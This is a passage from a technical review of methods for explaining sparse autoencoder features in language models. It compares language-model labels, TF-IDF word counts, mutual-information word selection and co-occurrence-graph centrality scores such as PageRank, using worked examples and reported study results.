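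Shin and Kim report that most of the features they tested received coherent labels. They tested only features whose directions had little overlap with the others, and they take the result as confirmation that this filter selects features with a single meaning. But they don't report how many features the explainer declined to label, or any test of whether it declines when given unrelated sentences. Without such a test, a high share of labels could mean that the features are coherent or that the explainer tends to find connections where there are none.

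Some of their examples suggest that the check can accept a wrong connection. The explainer labeled one feature "Rosetta & Rose Entities" and classified it as specific to an entity. One of its strongest sentences is about translation software called Rosetta, and another is about someone who attended Rosemont Elementary. The software and the school are unrelated, but both names begin with "Ros". The feature may well respond to those letters, much as the "buffer" feature seemed to respond to "buff".

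Another feature activates on a football club, a ship and a Greek hero, all called Ajax. Shin and Kim call it polysemantic, but someone looking at spelling could call it a coherent feature for the word "Ajax". An explainer needs criteria for what counts as a common thread before it can decide that there is none.

### Describing the model's state first

With all these prompts, the explainer infers what a feature represents from text. A 2026 proposal instead gives the explainer descriptions of the model's internal state. These come from a natural language autoencoder, a tool from Anthropic in which one model describes an internal vector in words and another tries to reconstruct the vector from the description.

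The method takes a feature's strongest examples and cuts each off at the token where the activation peaks. It runs the shortened text through the model, takes the internal vector at that last token, and has the autoencoder describe it. The explainer then receives these descriptions, each with an activation score from 1 to 10, and summarizes what they have in common. This is meant to help with features in the middle layers, which may represent something too abstract to be obvious from the words.

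The first experiment used 40 random features from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote labels for each feature from its five strongest examples, once using the autoencoder's descriptions and once using the texts themselves. A newer Claude model then used the labels to try to distinguish the feature's sixth to fifteenth strongest examples from texts that activate other features. Both methods scored close to chance. On a separate test of text similarity, about 40% of the labels from each method were closer to the wrong texts than to the right ones.

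The author blames how the experiment divided the examples. The top three examples for one feature are about earning money on Redbubble, a website for selling printed designs. The fourth seems to come from a shop that sells honey, the seventh is a software release note, and the eighth is about an Indian bandit. The label based on the texts mentions Redbubble, and the one based on the descriptions mentions guides to selling products online. The second label is broad enough to cover the honey shop, but neither label covers the release note or the bandit.

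This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest examples, their labels still scored well above chance, though they used forty examples rather than five, and a different model and SAE. Since the ordinary method also failed in this experiment, the results don't show whether the new method is better or worse.

Another problem is that each of the autoencoder's descriptions covers the whole internal vector, to which many features contribute, so the explainer may summarize something the vectors share that is unrelated to the feature. The labels in the experiment often referred to incomplete sentences and phrases, which would fit almost any vector from the middle of a sentence, because the model is about to predict the next word. Descriptions of vectors on which the feature is inactive could show the explainer what to disregard, but the experiment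 didn't include any.

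## How far can word counts go?

Counting words is cruder than asking a language model for a label, but anyone can check the result by hand, and every word it returns comes from the examples. With a language model's label, readers can't tell which words in the examples led to it.

### Five snippets about bone

Suppose a feature's five strongest examples contain these sets of words (the example is invented):

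1. the, bone, graft, cells
2. the, bone, marrow, cells
3. the, bone, fracture
4. the, osteomyelitis, infection
5. the, bone, infection

A raw count ranks "the" first because it appears in five snippets, while "bone" appears in four. But "the" also occurs in texts that don't activate the feature, so it doesn't help explain the feature. A useful score has to compare a word's frequency in the snippets with its frequency in the rest of the corpus.

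Let $q$ be the share of snippets that contain a word, and let $p$ be its background rate, the share of all texts in the corpus that contain it. Two possible scores for the word are $q/p$ and $q\log(1/p)$. The table gives both scores for four of the words, using natural logarithms and invented background rates.

| Word | Share of snippets | Background rate | Ratio | Share × log inverse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
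| the | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| bone | 80% | 2% | 40 | 3.13 |
| cells | 40% | 5% | 8 | 1.20 |
| osteomyelitis | 20% | 0.05% | 400 | 1.52 |

Both scores rank "the" last, but they rank different words first. The ratio puts "osteomyelitis", a bone infection, at the top, although the word occurs in only one snippet. Ratios generally have this weakness, because any text contains some rare words. If a corpus has 20,000 words that each occur in 0.05% of texts, the average text contains ten of them. Five random snippets would then contain about fifty, and nearly all of them would outrank "bone".

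The logarithm gives rarity less weight, so "bone" ranks first under the second score. A word found in only one snippet would rank higher only if it occurred in fewer than one in 6.25 million texts.

"Bone" still does not cover the fourth snippet. A doctor would see that all five snippets are about bone, because osteomyelitis is a bone disease, but in a word count "bone" and "osteomyelitis" are unrelated strings. Even "bone" and "bones" are counted separately unless someone merges them first. Counting also discards which words occur together. "Bone" and "cells" share two snippets here, but every score would be the same if "cells" had appeared in the fourth and fifth snippets instead. A co-occurrence graph keeps that information.

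### TF-IDF and its settings

The second score is a simple form of TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, a standard measure in text search. For a word $w$ in a text $x$, it is

$$\text{tf-idf}(w,x) = n_{w,x}\,\log\frac{N}{N_w},$$

where $n_{w,x}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of texts in the corpus, and $N_w$ is the number that contain the word. Averaging this over the five snippets gives the last column of the table, provided that each word counts at most once per snippet.

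Without that limit, one repetitive snippet can decide the result. If the first snippet used "graft" ten times, "graft" would average two occurrences per snippet and "bone" 0.8. *Beyond Top Words* (2026), which uses TF-IDF to describe the topics of document collections, reduces this problem by replacing each count with a logarithmic one, so ten occurrences count for about 3.3 times as much as one. It also drops common English words before scoring, along with words that occur in only one document or in more than 95% of them. These rules would remove "the" from the bone example, but would also remove it from the explanation of a feature that responds to "the".

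"Beyond Top Words" also describes a pooled version, c-TF-IDF, which joins the 50 documents that best represent a topic into one long text and counts its words. Long documents then have more influence than short ones because they contribute more words.

### A test on medical texts

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) tested whether TF-IDF terms predict when a feature is active. They studied medical search, in which an embedding model turns each question or passage into a vector and the system returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. They trained SAEs on these vectors, with an extra loss term that gives a question and its relevant passages similar features. Their main SAE has 3,072 features, 64 of which are active on each text. The training texts came from CURE, a benchmark with 244,600 texts, mostly passages from research articles, and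 2,000 questions from ten medical disciplines.

They calculated TF-IDF values for single words and two-word phrases in all the training texts. For each feature, they averaged the values over the five passages and five questions that activate it most strongly, and kept the terms with the highest averages. For feature 2177, these were "bone", "osteomyelitis", "cells", "bone grafts" and "recognised". The first four fit together well, but "recognised" is probably on the list only because it happened to appear in these ten texts.

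Bouchacourt and Brison also had MedGemma, a small medical language model, write a description from the same ten texts plus two passages on which the feature is inactive. For feature 2177, the description covers bone tissue, regeneration, remodeling and cells. It is easier to read than the list of terms but leaves out osteomyelitis, so a reader wouldn't learn that some of the strongest texts are about infection.

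In the test, MedGemma received the terms, the description or the example texts, and estimated the probability that the feature would be active on a new text. Each feature was tested on up to three new texts where it was among the 20 strongest features and up to three where it was inactive. None of these texts came from an article that had supplied an example. The table gives the correlation between MedGemma's estimates and the actual activity, averaged over features, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

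| Corpus | TF-IDF terms | Language model's description | Raw snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE (training corpus) | 0.439 | 0.440 | 0.308 |
| MIRIAD (medical articles) | 0.313 | 0.334 | 0.216 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition) | 0.236 | 0.257 | 0.190 |
| Medical sciences (online questions) | 0.281 | 0.286 | 0.173 |
| Bioinformatics (online questions) | 0.276 | 0.290 | 0.183 |
| Biology (online questions) | 0.235 | 0.226 | 0.142 |

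On CURE, the terms did as well as the description. Bouchacourt and Brison then reused the explanations from CURE unchanged on the five other corpora. All the correlations were lower there, and the description was slightly ahead on four of the five.

A correlation of 0.44 is modest. Given one activating and one inactive text from CURE, MedGemma would rate the activating one higher about 73% of the time with the terms and 74% with the description, compared with 50% by guessing. The test also left out weaker activations, those ranked 21st to 64th on a text. When Bouchacourt and Brison included them, MedGemma's average estimate from the terms fell from 0.53 for a text's five strongest features to 0.19 for its weakest, compared with 0.11 for inactive features.

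Raw snippets did worse partly because MedGemma gave inactive texts too high a probability of activating the feature. The average for inactive texts from CURE was 0.27 with the snippets, 0.11 with the terms and 0.06 with the description.

The ranking depends on which model makes the estimates. MedGemma had written the descriptions, which may have helped it use them. With another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, the terms beat the descriptions on all six corpora, and the raw snippets came first on CURE, at 0.382. With Gemma 3 4B, the terms beat the descriptions on four of the six. A much stronger model might get more out of the snippets than any of these. The study does show that an average of word weights, which takes little compute, can compete with a small language model's description.

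TF-IDF returns terms for any unit, even one with no clear meaning, so Bouchacourt and Brison ran the same procedure on the individual numbers in the original embedding vectors. The correlation on CURE was 0.190, less than half that of the sparse features. The terms' success therefore depended on the features as well as the counting.

Bouchacourt and Brison also asked five medical experts to predict activity from the features' generated descriptions. The experts saw 30 passages, half activating, and rated each on a four-point scale. Their averaged ratings correlated at 0.81 with the actual activity, and they classified 27 passages correctly. The 30 features were drawn at random from the 60 with the best interpretability scores, out of more than 2,000, so the result shows how well people can do with the best descriptions and can't be compared with the average of 0.44. It also doesn't test the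 TF-IDF terms, since the experts apparently read the language model's descriptions.

### When a feature responds to one token

Word counts suit the medical features unusually well because each feature has one activation for a whole text, so every word in the text may have contributed to it. Most of the SAEs described so far give each token its own activation. If a feature is active on only one token of a 32-token snippet, counting words across the snippet gives the other 31 tokens as much weight as the active one.

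Counting only the most strongly activating token in each snippet avoids this, and for some features it is enough. *SAEVerbalizer* describes a feature whose strongest token is always "forever", in varied contexts. Neuronpedia's label refers to lasting, enduring and eternal states, which would wrongly include "permanent" if the feature responds only to "forever". In a similar case from *SAEExplainer* (2026), the trigger is the word "Hates" in film titles, but an existing label described third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit that label didn't activate the feature. Counting the strongest tokens would have identified "Hates", but not that it had to appear in a film title.

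Counting words fails on another feature described in "SAEVerbalizer", one that is active at the start of "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume". If each word occurs once, the count shows no pattern, although a person would easily see the shared "gu". Counting groups of letters would reveal it, but someone would first have to suspect that the pattern was in the spelling. Counting peak tokens also fails when the feature depends on an earlier word. For "don't stop", the count returns only "stop".

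### The frequency-bias argument

Wu, Yuan and colleagues argue that a feature's strongest examples tend to reveal repeated wording even when the feature also represents a topic (*Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). They call this frequency bias. For one feature, the five strongest spans mention a school, a ceiling, a valley, written content and a technology business, but all five end in "again".

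Their argument starts from a simple model of how people write. A text begins with a topic, represented by a vector $e_{c_0}$. Before each word, the topic shifts by a small random step,

$$e_{c_n} = e_{c_{n-1}} + e_{\epsilon_n},$$

and the writer then picks a word that fits the current topic. Every word therefore reflects the starting topic and the steps taken since. Wu and colleagues treat the starting topic as the subject of the text and the steps as linguistic patterns. A text of $N$ words has one starting topic but $N$ steps, so linguistic patterns are far more numerous. An SAE reconstructs each token's vector separately, and nothing in its training makes it keep the two kinds of information apart. They conclude that features store both, and that the more frequent linguistic patterns dominate the strongest examples.

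The model doesn't fully support this conclusion. There is only one starting topic, but it influences all $N$ words, so its influence appears $N$ times in the SAE's training data. Random shifts in topic are also an odd way to represent grammar or set phrases. Repeated wording in the examples is a bias only if the feature represents more than that wording, and a feature whose strongest spans all end in "again" may simply respond to that word.

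### Choosing words by mutual information

To avoid repeated phrases, Wu and colleagues leave out the examples altogether. They take a fixed vocabulary, in which each word appears once however common it is, and look for the words that carry the most information about the feature's direction. Let $v_f$ be the direction of feature $f$, and let $u_w$ be the output embedding of word $w$, the vector that the model uses to score $w$ as the next word. They choose the set of $M$ words with the largest value of

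$$\sum_{w} p(w\mid f)\,\log p(f\mid w),$$

where

$$p(w\mid f)=\frac{e^{u_w\cdot v_f}}{\sum_{w'} e^{u_{w'}\cdot v_f}}, \qquad p(f\mid w)=\frac{e^{u_w\cdot v_f}}{\sum_{f'} e^{u_w\cdot v_{f'}}}.$$

The first probability is high if the feature's direction fits this word better than other words, and the second is high if the word fits this feature better than other features. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* explains that the second is needed because frequent words often have long embedding vectors, so they can score highly for many features at once. Such words are little help in explaining any one feature.

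As written, though, the formula gives higher scores to irrelevant words. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so every relevant word lowers the sum, while a word with $p(w\mid f)$ close to zero barely changes it. Comparing $p(f\mid w)$ with $1/F$, where $F$ is the number of features, fixes this. The table shows the difference for a bone feature in an SAE with 65,536 features, using invented probabilities.

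| Word | $p(w\mid f)$ | $p(f\mid w)$ | $p(w\mid f)\log p(f\mid w)$ | $p(w\mid f)\log\big(F\,p(f\mid w)\big)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bone | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.46 | 0.65 |
| the | 0.1 | 1/65,536 | −1.11 | 0 |
| lamp | 0.00001 | 1/65,536 | −0.0001 | 0 |

The original formula puts "lamp" first, and the corrected one puts "bone" first. Many of the word lists Wu and colleagues published have a recognizable theme, so their program presumably does something closer to the corrected formula.

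The corrected score works much like TF-IDF. "The" gets zero because it fits all features equally, just as it got zero in the five snippets because it occurs in all texts. Wu and colleagues note that TF-IDF can be derived from the same mutual-information objective. They didn't use TF-IDF because it relies on assumptions about how words are spread over documents, and they say those assumptions don't hold for features.

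### What the success rates measure

Wu and colleagues tested their method on an SAE for layer 8 of the 32-layer model Mistral-7B-Instruct. They compared the method's ten best words with two kinds of evidence from examples: the five most strongly activating text spans, each up to ten tokens long, and the output of Neuron to Graph, which masks words that contribute little to a span's activation. GPT-4o mini summarized each set of words or spans, then judged in a separate request whether they represented the summary well. An explanation counted as a success if it received one of the top two of four grades.

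| Method | Success among features active on the validation texts | Success among all features |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest spans | 59.16% | 23.17% |
| Neuron to Graph | 38.79% | 15.13% |
| Mutual information | 67.39% | 66.98% |

The last column mostly reflects how many features each method could be applied to. Its figures for the two example-based methods are about 39% of those in the middle column, which implies that about 61% of the features were never active on the 12 million validation tokens. Those features had no spans to summarize, so both methods failed on them automatically. The mutual-information method needs only the feature's direction, which every feature has.

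The middle column compares the methods on features that all of them could explain. However, GPT-4o mini judged only whether the words fit a summary it had written from those same words. It did not use the summary to predict where the feature would be active, whereas MedGemma made such predictions in the medical study. A list of words can be coherent and still have nothing to do with the texts that activate the feature.

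The judge may also have been too lenient. One published list consists of "construction", "variety", "manual", "design", "fit", "dinner", "brand", "craft", "lunch" and "um", which GPT-4o mini summarized as culinary arts and craftsmanship. Only two of the ten words are about food. Features that were never active on the validation texts also had an implied success rate of nearly 67%, almost the same as the others. Those features may be just as meaningful but rarer, or GPT-4o mini may produce a theme for most lists of ten words. A control with randomly chosen words would help distinguish these explanations, but Wu and colleagues don't report one.

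A summary of the spans can also miss a simpler explanation. For one feature, all five spans end in "bead", "beads" or "beaded", but GPT-4o mini summarized them as handmade or artisanal jewelry. A word count that merged the three forms would have returned "bead", which is probably closer to what activates the feature.

### Words from the examples or from the direction

The words from a feature's direction are the ones it promotes in the output, which may differ from the words that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on strong examples were usually better at predicting which texts activate a feature, while those based on promoted tokens were usually better at predicting its effect on the output. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6% of the example-based descriptions passed the input test, compared with 71.2% of those based on promoted tokens.

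Output embeddings are especially questionable in early layers. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared features with both output embeddings and input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. They counted a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the first layers passed this test with output embeddings, but more than half did in the last layer. With input embeddings, the pattern reversed, and the share became negligible after the first third of the model.

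Wu and colleagues studied features from a layer a quarter of the way through a similar model, and these results suggest that output words are a poor guide at that depth. Their method may still find themes that Liu and Deng's test would miss, because they were looking for varied words about a topic, while the test favors variants of one word, such as "trust" and "distrust".

For a feature with no known examples, an explanation may have to start from the feature's direction. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 Gemma 2 features that Neuronpedia had classed as dead because no text in its dataset activated them. They generated new prompts from the tokens most closely tied to each feature's direction. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and updates, but only 9.1% of those in the MLP layers. They tried 1,600 prompts per feature,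 so some of the successes may have been due to chance. In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt was just the marker that opens every text, followed by a single token.

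## How are tokens scored on a co-occurrence graph?

A score from a co-occurrence graph ranks each word by its links to the other words in a feature's strongest examples. In the bone example, "bone" shares a snippet with six of the seven other words, so it is a plausible candidate for what the snippets have in common.

The idea comes from PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. Two papers adapted it to text in 2004. *TextRank* (Mihalcea and Tarau, 2004) made words the nodes of a graph to find keywords for a single document. *LexRank* (Erkan and Radev, 2004) used whole sentences as nodes to summarize several news articles about the same event. To explain a sparse feature this way, one pools its high-activation examples and treats them as a single document.

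### From windows to edges

Researchers first cut a window of text around each strong activation. Each distinct token in these windows becomes a node, and an edge joins two tokens that appear in the same window, weighted by the number of windows they share. Researchers often drop the weakest edges, because two tokens can share a single window by chance.

Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, built graphs like this for 2,048 features of an SAE for GPT-2. They counted an activation as strong if it exceeded the feature's median, and used at most 200 strong activations per feature. They set the window size to 10, kept the 30 most frequent tokens as nodes, and dropped every edge with a weight below 3.

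In the bone example, each snippet can serve as one window. "The" and "bone" share four snippets, so their edge has a weight of 4. The edges "the"–"cells", "the"–"infection" and "bone"–"cells" have a weight of 2, and the other eleven edges have a weight of 1. A minimum weight of 2 would leave "graft", "marrow", "fracture" and "osteomyelitis" with no edges. The minimum of 3 that Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues used would leave only the edge "the"–"bone". That cutoff makes sense for 200 windows but not for five, so the calculations below keep every edge.

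Keyword extractors usually slide a much shorter window along the text. *STRICT* (Rahman and Roy, 2018) uses TextRank to suggest search terms to programmers looking for the code that a change request is about. After common words are removed, the title of one request reads "Custom search hierarchically java search view". A window of two words then links "search" to "custom", "hierarchically", "java" and "view". Removing common words first creates some of these links, such as the one between "search" and "hierarchically", which had three words between them in the original title.

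Splitting words into tokens can inflate edge weights, a problem keyword extractors don't have. A language model might split "osteomyelitis" into three tokens. Each would count as a separate neighbor of "infection", raising the total edge weight of "infection" from 4 to 6 although the text is the same. Joining the pieces into whole words before building the graph avoids this.

### Weighted degree, eigenvector centrality and PageRank

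The simplest score for a token is its weighted degree, the sum of the weights of its edges:

$$s_i = \sum_j w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between tokens $i$ and $j$. For "bone", this is 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 10.

When each snippet is one window, a word's weighted degree is also the sum, over the snippets that contain it, of the number of other words in each snippet. For "bone", this is 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10. Weighted degree is then a word count in which longer snippets weigh more. Moving "cells" from the first two snippets to the last two would leave every word count unchanged, but it would lower "bone" from 10 to 9 and raise "infection" from 4 to 6, only because it would change the lengths of the snippets. The graph stores which words appear together, but weighted degree makes little use of that information.

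Eigenvector centrality gives more credit for links to tokens that are themselves central. Each token's score $x_i$ is proportional to the weighted sum of its neighbors' scores:

$$\lambda x_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of edge weights. To find the scores, one can start by giving every token a score of 1, replace each score with the weighted sum of its neighbors' scores, rescale the results, and repeat until the scores stop changing.

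PageRank also gives credit for central neighbors, but each neighbor divides its score among its edges. A link from a token with few other links is therefore worth more. Mihalcea and Tarau's version for weighted graphs is

$$S_i = (1-d) + d\sum_j \frac{w_{ij}}{s_j}\,S_j,$$

where $d$ is the damping factor, which they set to 0.85. The usual interpretation is a random walk. With probability 0.85, a walker at token $j$ follows one of its edges, chosen in proportion to its weight. With probability 0.15, the walker jumps to a token picked at random from the whole graph. A token's score is proportional to how often the walker visits it in the long run. Erkan and Radev's formula uses $d$ for the probability of a jump, so a value of 0.15 there corresponds to 0.85 here.

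The table gives the scores for the five snippets. The eigenvector scores are scaled so that the highest is 1, and the last two columns give the share of time the walker spends at each token.

| Token | Weighted degree | Eigenvector centrality | Random walk without jumps | PageRank, $d=0.85$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 12 | 1.00 | 28.6% | 26.9% |
| bone | 10 | 0.94 | 23.8% | 22.3% |
| cells | 6 | 0.65 | 14.3% | 13.8% |
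| infection | 4 | 0.44 | 9.5% | 10.1% |
| graft | 3 | 0.36 | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| marrow | 3 | 0.36 | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| fracture | 2 | 0.27 | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| osteomyelitis | 2 | 0.20 | 4.8% | 5.9% |

All the scores rank "the" first and "bone" second. They differ only in how they rank "fracture" and "osteomyelitis", which have the same weighted degree. Eigenvector centrality ranks "fracture" higher because one of its two neighbors is "bone", which is more central than "infection". PageRank ranks "osteomyelitis" higher because it receives a quarter of the score of "infection", while "fracture" receives only a tenth of the score of "bone".

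PageRank stays so close to weighted degree for a mathematical reason. Without jumps, a random walk on a connected undirected graph spends time at each token in exact proportion to its weighted degree. To see why, let $S$ be the sum of all the weighted degrees, which is 42 here, and suppose that each token $j$ starts with a share of $s_j/S$. At the next step, it passes the fraction $w_{ij}/s_j$ of its share to token $i$, which is $w_{ij}/S$. Adding up what token $i$ receives from all its neighbors gives

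$$\sum_j \frac{w_{ij}}{S} = \frac{s_i}{S},$$

the share it started with. The shares no longer change, so "the" keeps 12/42 and "bone" keeps 10/42. The walk also reaches these shares from any starting point, unless the graph consists of two groups with edges only between them, in which case the walker keeps alternating between the groups.

On an undirected graph, then, PageRank differs from weighted degree only because of the jumps. They make the scores slightly more equal, lowering the score of "the" by less than two percentage points. The jumps are mainly for graphs with disconnected parts. If the fifth snippet were missing and "the" were removed, "osteomyelitis" and "infection" would be linked only to each other, and a walker that started at either word could never reach "bone" without a jump.

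Mihalcea and Tarau attribute TextRank's success largely to its use of information from the whole graph, not just each word's own links. The calculation above gives a reason to doubt this for undirected graphs, and so do Erkan and Radev's results. They scored automatic summaries by the words they shared with human ones. On 50 sets of news articles, summaries based on degree averaged 0.371 and those based on their version of PageRank averaged 0.374, while randomly chosen sentences scored 0.324. They concluded that degree may already be good enough.

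Some methods look for a tightly linked group of words instead of ranking words individually. *Perturb and Combine to Identify Influential Spreaders in Real-World Networks* (2018) compares PageRank with the k-core, the part of a graph that remains after repeatedly deleting every node with fewer than $k$ neighbors. In the bone example, the highest $k$ that leaves any words is 3. The remaining words are "the", "bone", "cells", "graft" and "marrow", so the k-core removes every word about infection but not "the".

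### Keeping "the" from coming first

Deleting "the" before building the graph solves the problem in this example. The other words no longer have edges to "the", which leaves "bone" with a weighted degree of 6, a third of the total. "Cells" has 4, and "graft", "marrow" and "infection" have 2 each.

Mihalcea and Tarau kept only nouns and adjectives, which worked best of the filters they tried and significantly better than removing a list of common words. But they were looking for keywords, which are mostly nouns and adjectives anyway. For the feature that activates on "don't stop", a standard list of common words could remove "don't", and keeping only nouns and adjectives would remove both words.

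A smaller change is to keep the graph and alter only where the walker jumps. *Back to the Basics* (Ushio, Liberatore and Camacho-Collados, 2021) makes jumps to a word more likely the higher its TF-IDF score, so that the walker never jumps to a word that occurs in every text. But the walker still follows edges 85% of the time, and many of those lead to "the". With the invented background rates from the word-count table, plus 5% for "infection" and 1% each for "graft", "marrow" and "fracture", "the" falls from 26.9% to 25.6% in the bone example and "bone" rises from 22.3% to 24.4%, so "the" still comes first. Ushio and colleagues had already filtered common words out of their candidate phrases, so they did not rely on the jumps alone to solve this problem.

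Correcting the scores with information from the snippets alone doesn't work well either. RAKE, as Ushio and colleagues explain, divides the number of different words that a word appears with by the word's frequency. This gives "the" the lowest score, 7/5 = 1.4, but "bone" gets only 6/4 = 1.5, while "graft" and "marrow", which occur once each, come first with 3. RAKE penalizes both "the" and "bone" because both are in most of the snippets. Distinguishing them requires the rest of the corpus, where "the" is still common and "bone" is not.

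Comparing how often two words appear together in the snippets with how often they do so in the whole corpus can give common words too much weight. For example, four of the five snippets contain both "the" and "bone". Only 2% of all texts contain "bone", so at most 2% contain both words. The pair would therefore seem highly distinctive, and "the" would keep nearly all the weight of its edge with "bone".

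A better comparison asks how many of the snippets containing "bone" would contain "the" anyway. Let $n_i$ be the number of snippets that contain token $i$, and let $p_i$ be its background rate. The corrected weight is then

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij} - \max(n_i\,p_j,\; n_j\,p_i),$$

with negative results set to zero. Four snippets contain "bone", and "the" has a background rate of 100%, so the expected number of shared snippets is 4 and the edge between them disappears. So do all the other edges of "the". The edge between "bone" and "cells" barely changes, from 2 to 1.8, because "cells" occurs in only 5% of texts. This has nearly the same effect as deleting "the", but it needs no list of common words, and it would keep a common word that appeared in the snippets far more often than usual.

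Edges can also take account of how strongly the feature responds. In the plain graph, a snippet with an activation of 2 adds as much to an edge as one with an activation of 10. If each shared snippet instead adds its peak activation $a_x$, the weight becomes

$$w_{ij} = \sum_{x\,\ni\, i,j} a_x,$$

where the sum covers the snippets $x$ that contain both tokens. Suppose the five snippets have activations of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. "The", "bone" and "cells" still come first, with weighted degrees of 78, 70 and 54. But "graft" now has 30 and "infection" only 12, whereas "infection" was ahead before. This is useful if weak activations are mostly noise. If the feature responds weakly to a second topic, however, the weighting makes that topic harder to find, as does using only the strongest examples.

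### Examples or concepts as nodes

The nodes can also be whole examples, with edges that measure how similar two examples are. The same scoring method then ranks the most typical example highest. To compare sentences, Mihalcea and Tarau divide the number of shared words by the sum of the logarithms of the two lengths, so that long sentences don't score highly just because they contain more words.

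By this measure, with "the" excluded, the fifth snippet, which contains only "bone" and "infection", is the most central of the five. Its weighted degree is 2.56, compared with 2.03 for each of the first two snippets, 1.84 for the third and 0.72 for the fourth. It is the only snippet that shares a word with every other one. A reader can learn from it that the feature is related to both bone and infection, which the top-ranked word alone would not show. But a typical example is still a whole text, and the reader has to work out which parts of it matter.

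Erkan and Radev measured similarity with TF-IDF, which rates two sentences as similar when they share distinctive words. In one set of eleven sentences about a 1998 standoff between Iraq and the United Nations, the most central sentence reports that Iraq would not reverse its decision to end cooperation with weapons inspectors. It contains nearly everything in two of the other sentences and overlaps with several more. A sentence full of rare words would not rank first unless other sentences used those words too, so a single mention of osteomyelitis would have little influence.

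Erkan and Radev's results depend on which edges they keep. The same sentence ranks first whether the minimum similarity is 0.1 or 0.2. With a minimum of 0.3, the graph breaks up into pairs and single sentences, and all eleven sentences get the same score. The method tolerates some irrelevant material, though. When Erkan and Radev added two unrelated articles to each set of ten, the quality of the summaries fell only slightly. The method might also tolerate a few strays in a list of high-activation examples, provided the rest have a common theme.

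Edges based on meaning could also link words that never appear together. *Graph-based Semantical Extractive Text Analysis* (Samizadeh, 2022) runs TextRank on a graph that weights each edge by the similarity of the two words' embedding vectors. Such a graph would probably link "bone" and "osteomyelitis", which don't share a snippet. Samizadeh had no reference keywords to test this version and reports only that the results seemed meaningful. The edges would also come from the embedding model's training data rather than the feature's examples, so a word could score highly because the embedding model gives it many similar neighbors.

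For features of image models, the nodes could be concepts such as "white throat" or "black eyes", with an edge between two concepts that describe the same image. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses annotated concepts without a graph, and measures how often each concept recurs among the images that activate a feature most strongly. For one feature, those images share a white throat and black eyes. If every image has both, counting concepts is enough to find them, and edges aren't needed.

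*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) uses the sparse features themselves as nodes. A feature counts as present in a sentence if its highest activation there exceeds a threshold, and features that are often present together in a textbook become neighbors in the graph. A central feature appears alongside many others, but knowing this is little help in working out what activates it.

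### Evidence from keyword extraction

Mihalcea and Tarau tested TextRank on 500 abstracts of computer science and information technology papers, for which professional indexers had chosen keywords. With a window of two words, 31.2% of TextRank's keywords matched the indexers', and it found 43.1% of the indexers' keywords. The harmonic mean of these percentages was 36.2, compared with 33.9 for the best earlier system, which was trained on 1,000 abstracts with known keywords. With windows of three to ten words, TextRank's score fell to between 32 and 33. Giving the edges a direction, from each word to the next or the reverse, didn't improve the score.

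One of the abstracts, about systems of linear equations and inequalities over the natural numbers, shows how a graph score can differ from a count. The most frequent word is "systems", with four occurrences, followed by "types", "solutions" and "minimal". TextRank's top words are "numbers", "inequations", "linear" and "diophantine". These describe the subject better, although "numbers" occurs only once.

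Ushio and colleagues later compared word counts and graph scores on 15 collections of English documents. The table gives the percentage of each method's top five phrases that matched human keywords, averaged over the collections.

| Method | Matches in the top five |
|---|---|
| First phrases in the document | 16.6% |
| Word frequency | 8.4% |
| TF-IDF | 20.0% |
| TextRank (unweighted edges) | 19.0% |
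| SingleRank (edges weighted by shared windows) | 21.1% |
| SingleRank with jumps based on TF-IDF | 21.8% |

Graph scores did much better than raw frequency but only about as well as TF-IDF. Weighting the edges by the number of shared windows added two points to TextRank, and jumps based on TF-IDF added less than one more. These figures are averages, and the results varied widely between collections. On news articles, TF-IDF matched 39.0% and SingleRank 30.5%, but on biomedical articles, SingleRank matched 10.6% and TF-IDF 6.7%.

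Graph scores are still used to find keywords. *Letting the Data Speak* (Arana-Catania, Conisbee and Kidd, 2026) tested TextRank and SingleRank, among other methods, on an online archive of family stories from the Second World War. It found that statistical methods returned mostly suitable keywords but missed many others, and that no single method was enough.

No published study seems to explain sparse features by ranking tokens by their centrality in a co-occurrence graph. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues come closest. They calculate each token's weighted degree, but they use it to compare the shapes of different features' graphs, ignoring which tokens the nodes represent. The case for centrality scores as explanations therefore rests on their use in keyword extraction, a different task. A document usually has a subject that its author repeats and develops, whereas a feature's strongest examples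 come from unrelated documents and may share only a suffix or a punctuation mark. Indexers also choose keywords to describe a text, while an explanation of a feature should predict when the feature will be active.

The setup of Bouchacourt and Brison's medical study could be reused to test centrality scores on features. MedGemma could repeat its predictions using the ten words with the highest PageRank scores instead of the TF-IDF terms. If the new predictions were no more accurate, there would be little reason to build the graph for those features.

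## What does co-occurrence assume, and does the graph add anything?

A token scores highly on a co-occurrence graph when it appears near strong activations along with many other tokens. For such a token to explain the feature, the tokens near a strong activation must be relevant to that activation, and tokens that appear together must express one concept. Each window must also be a separate piece of evidence, and the order of the tokens must not matter. Each of these four assumptions is false for some ordinary features.

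### Words that replace each other

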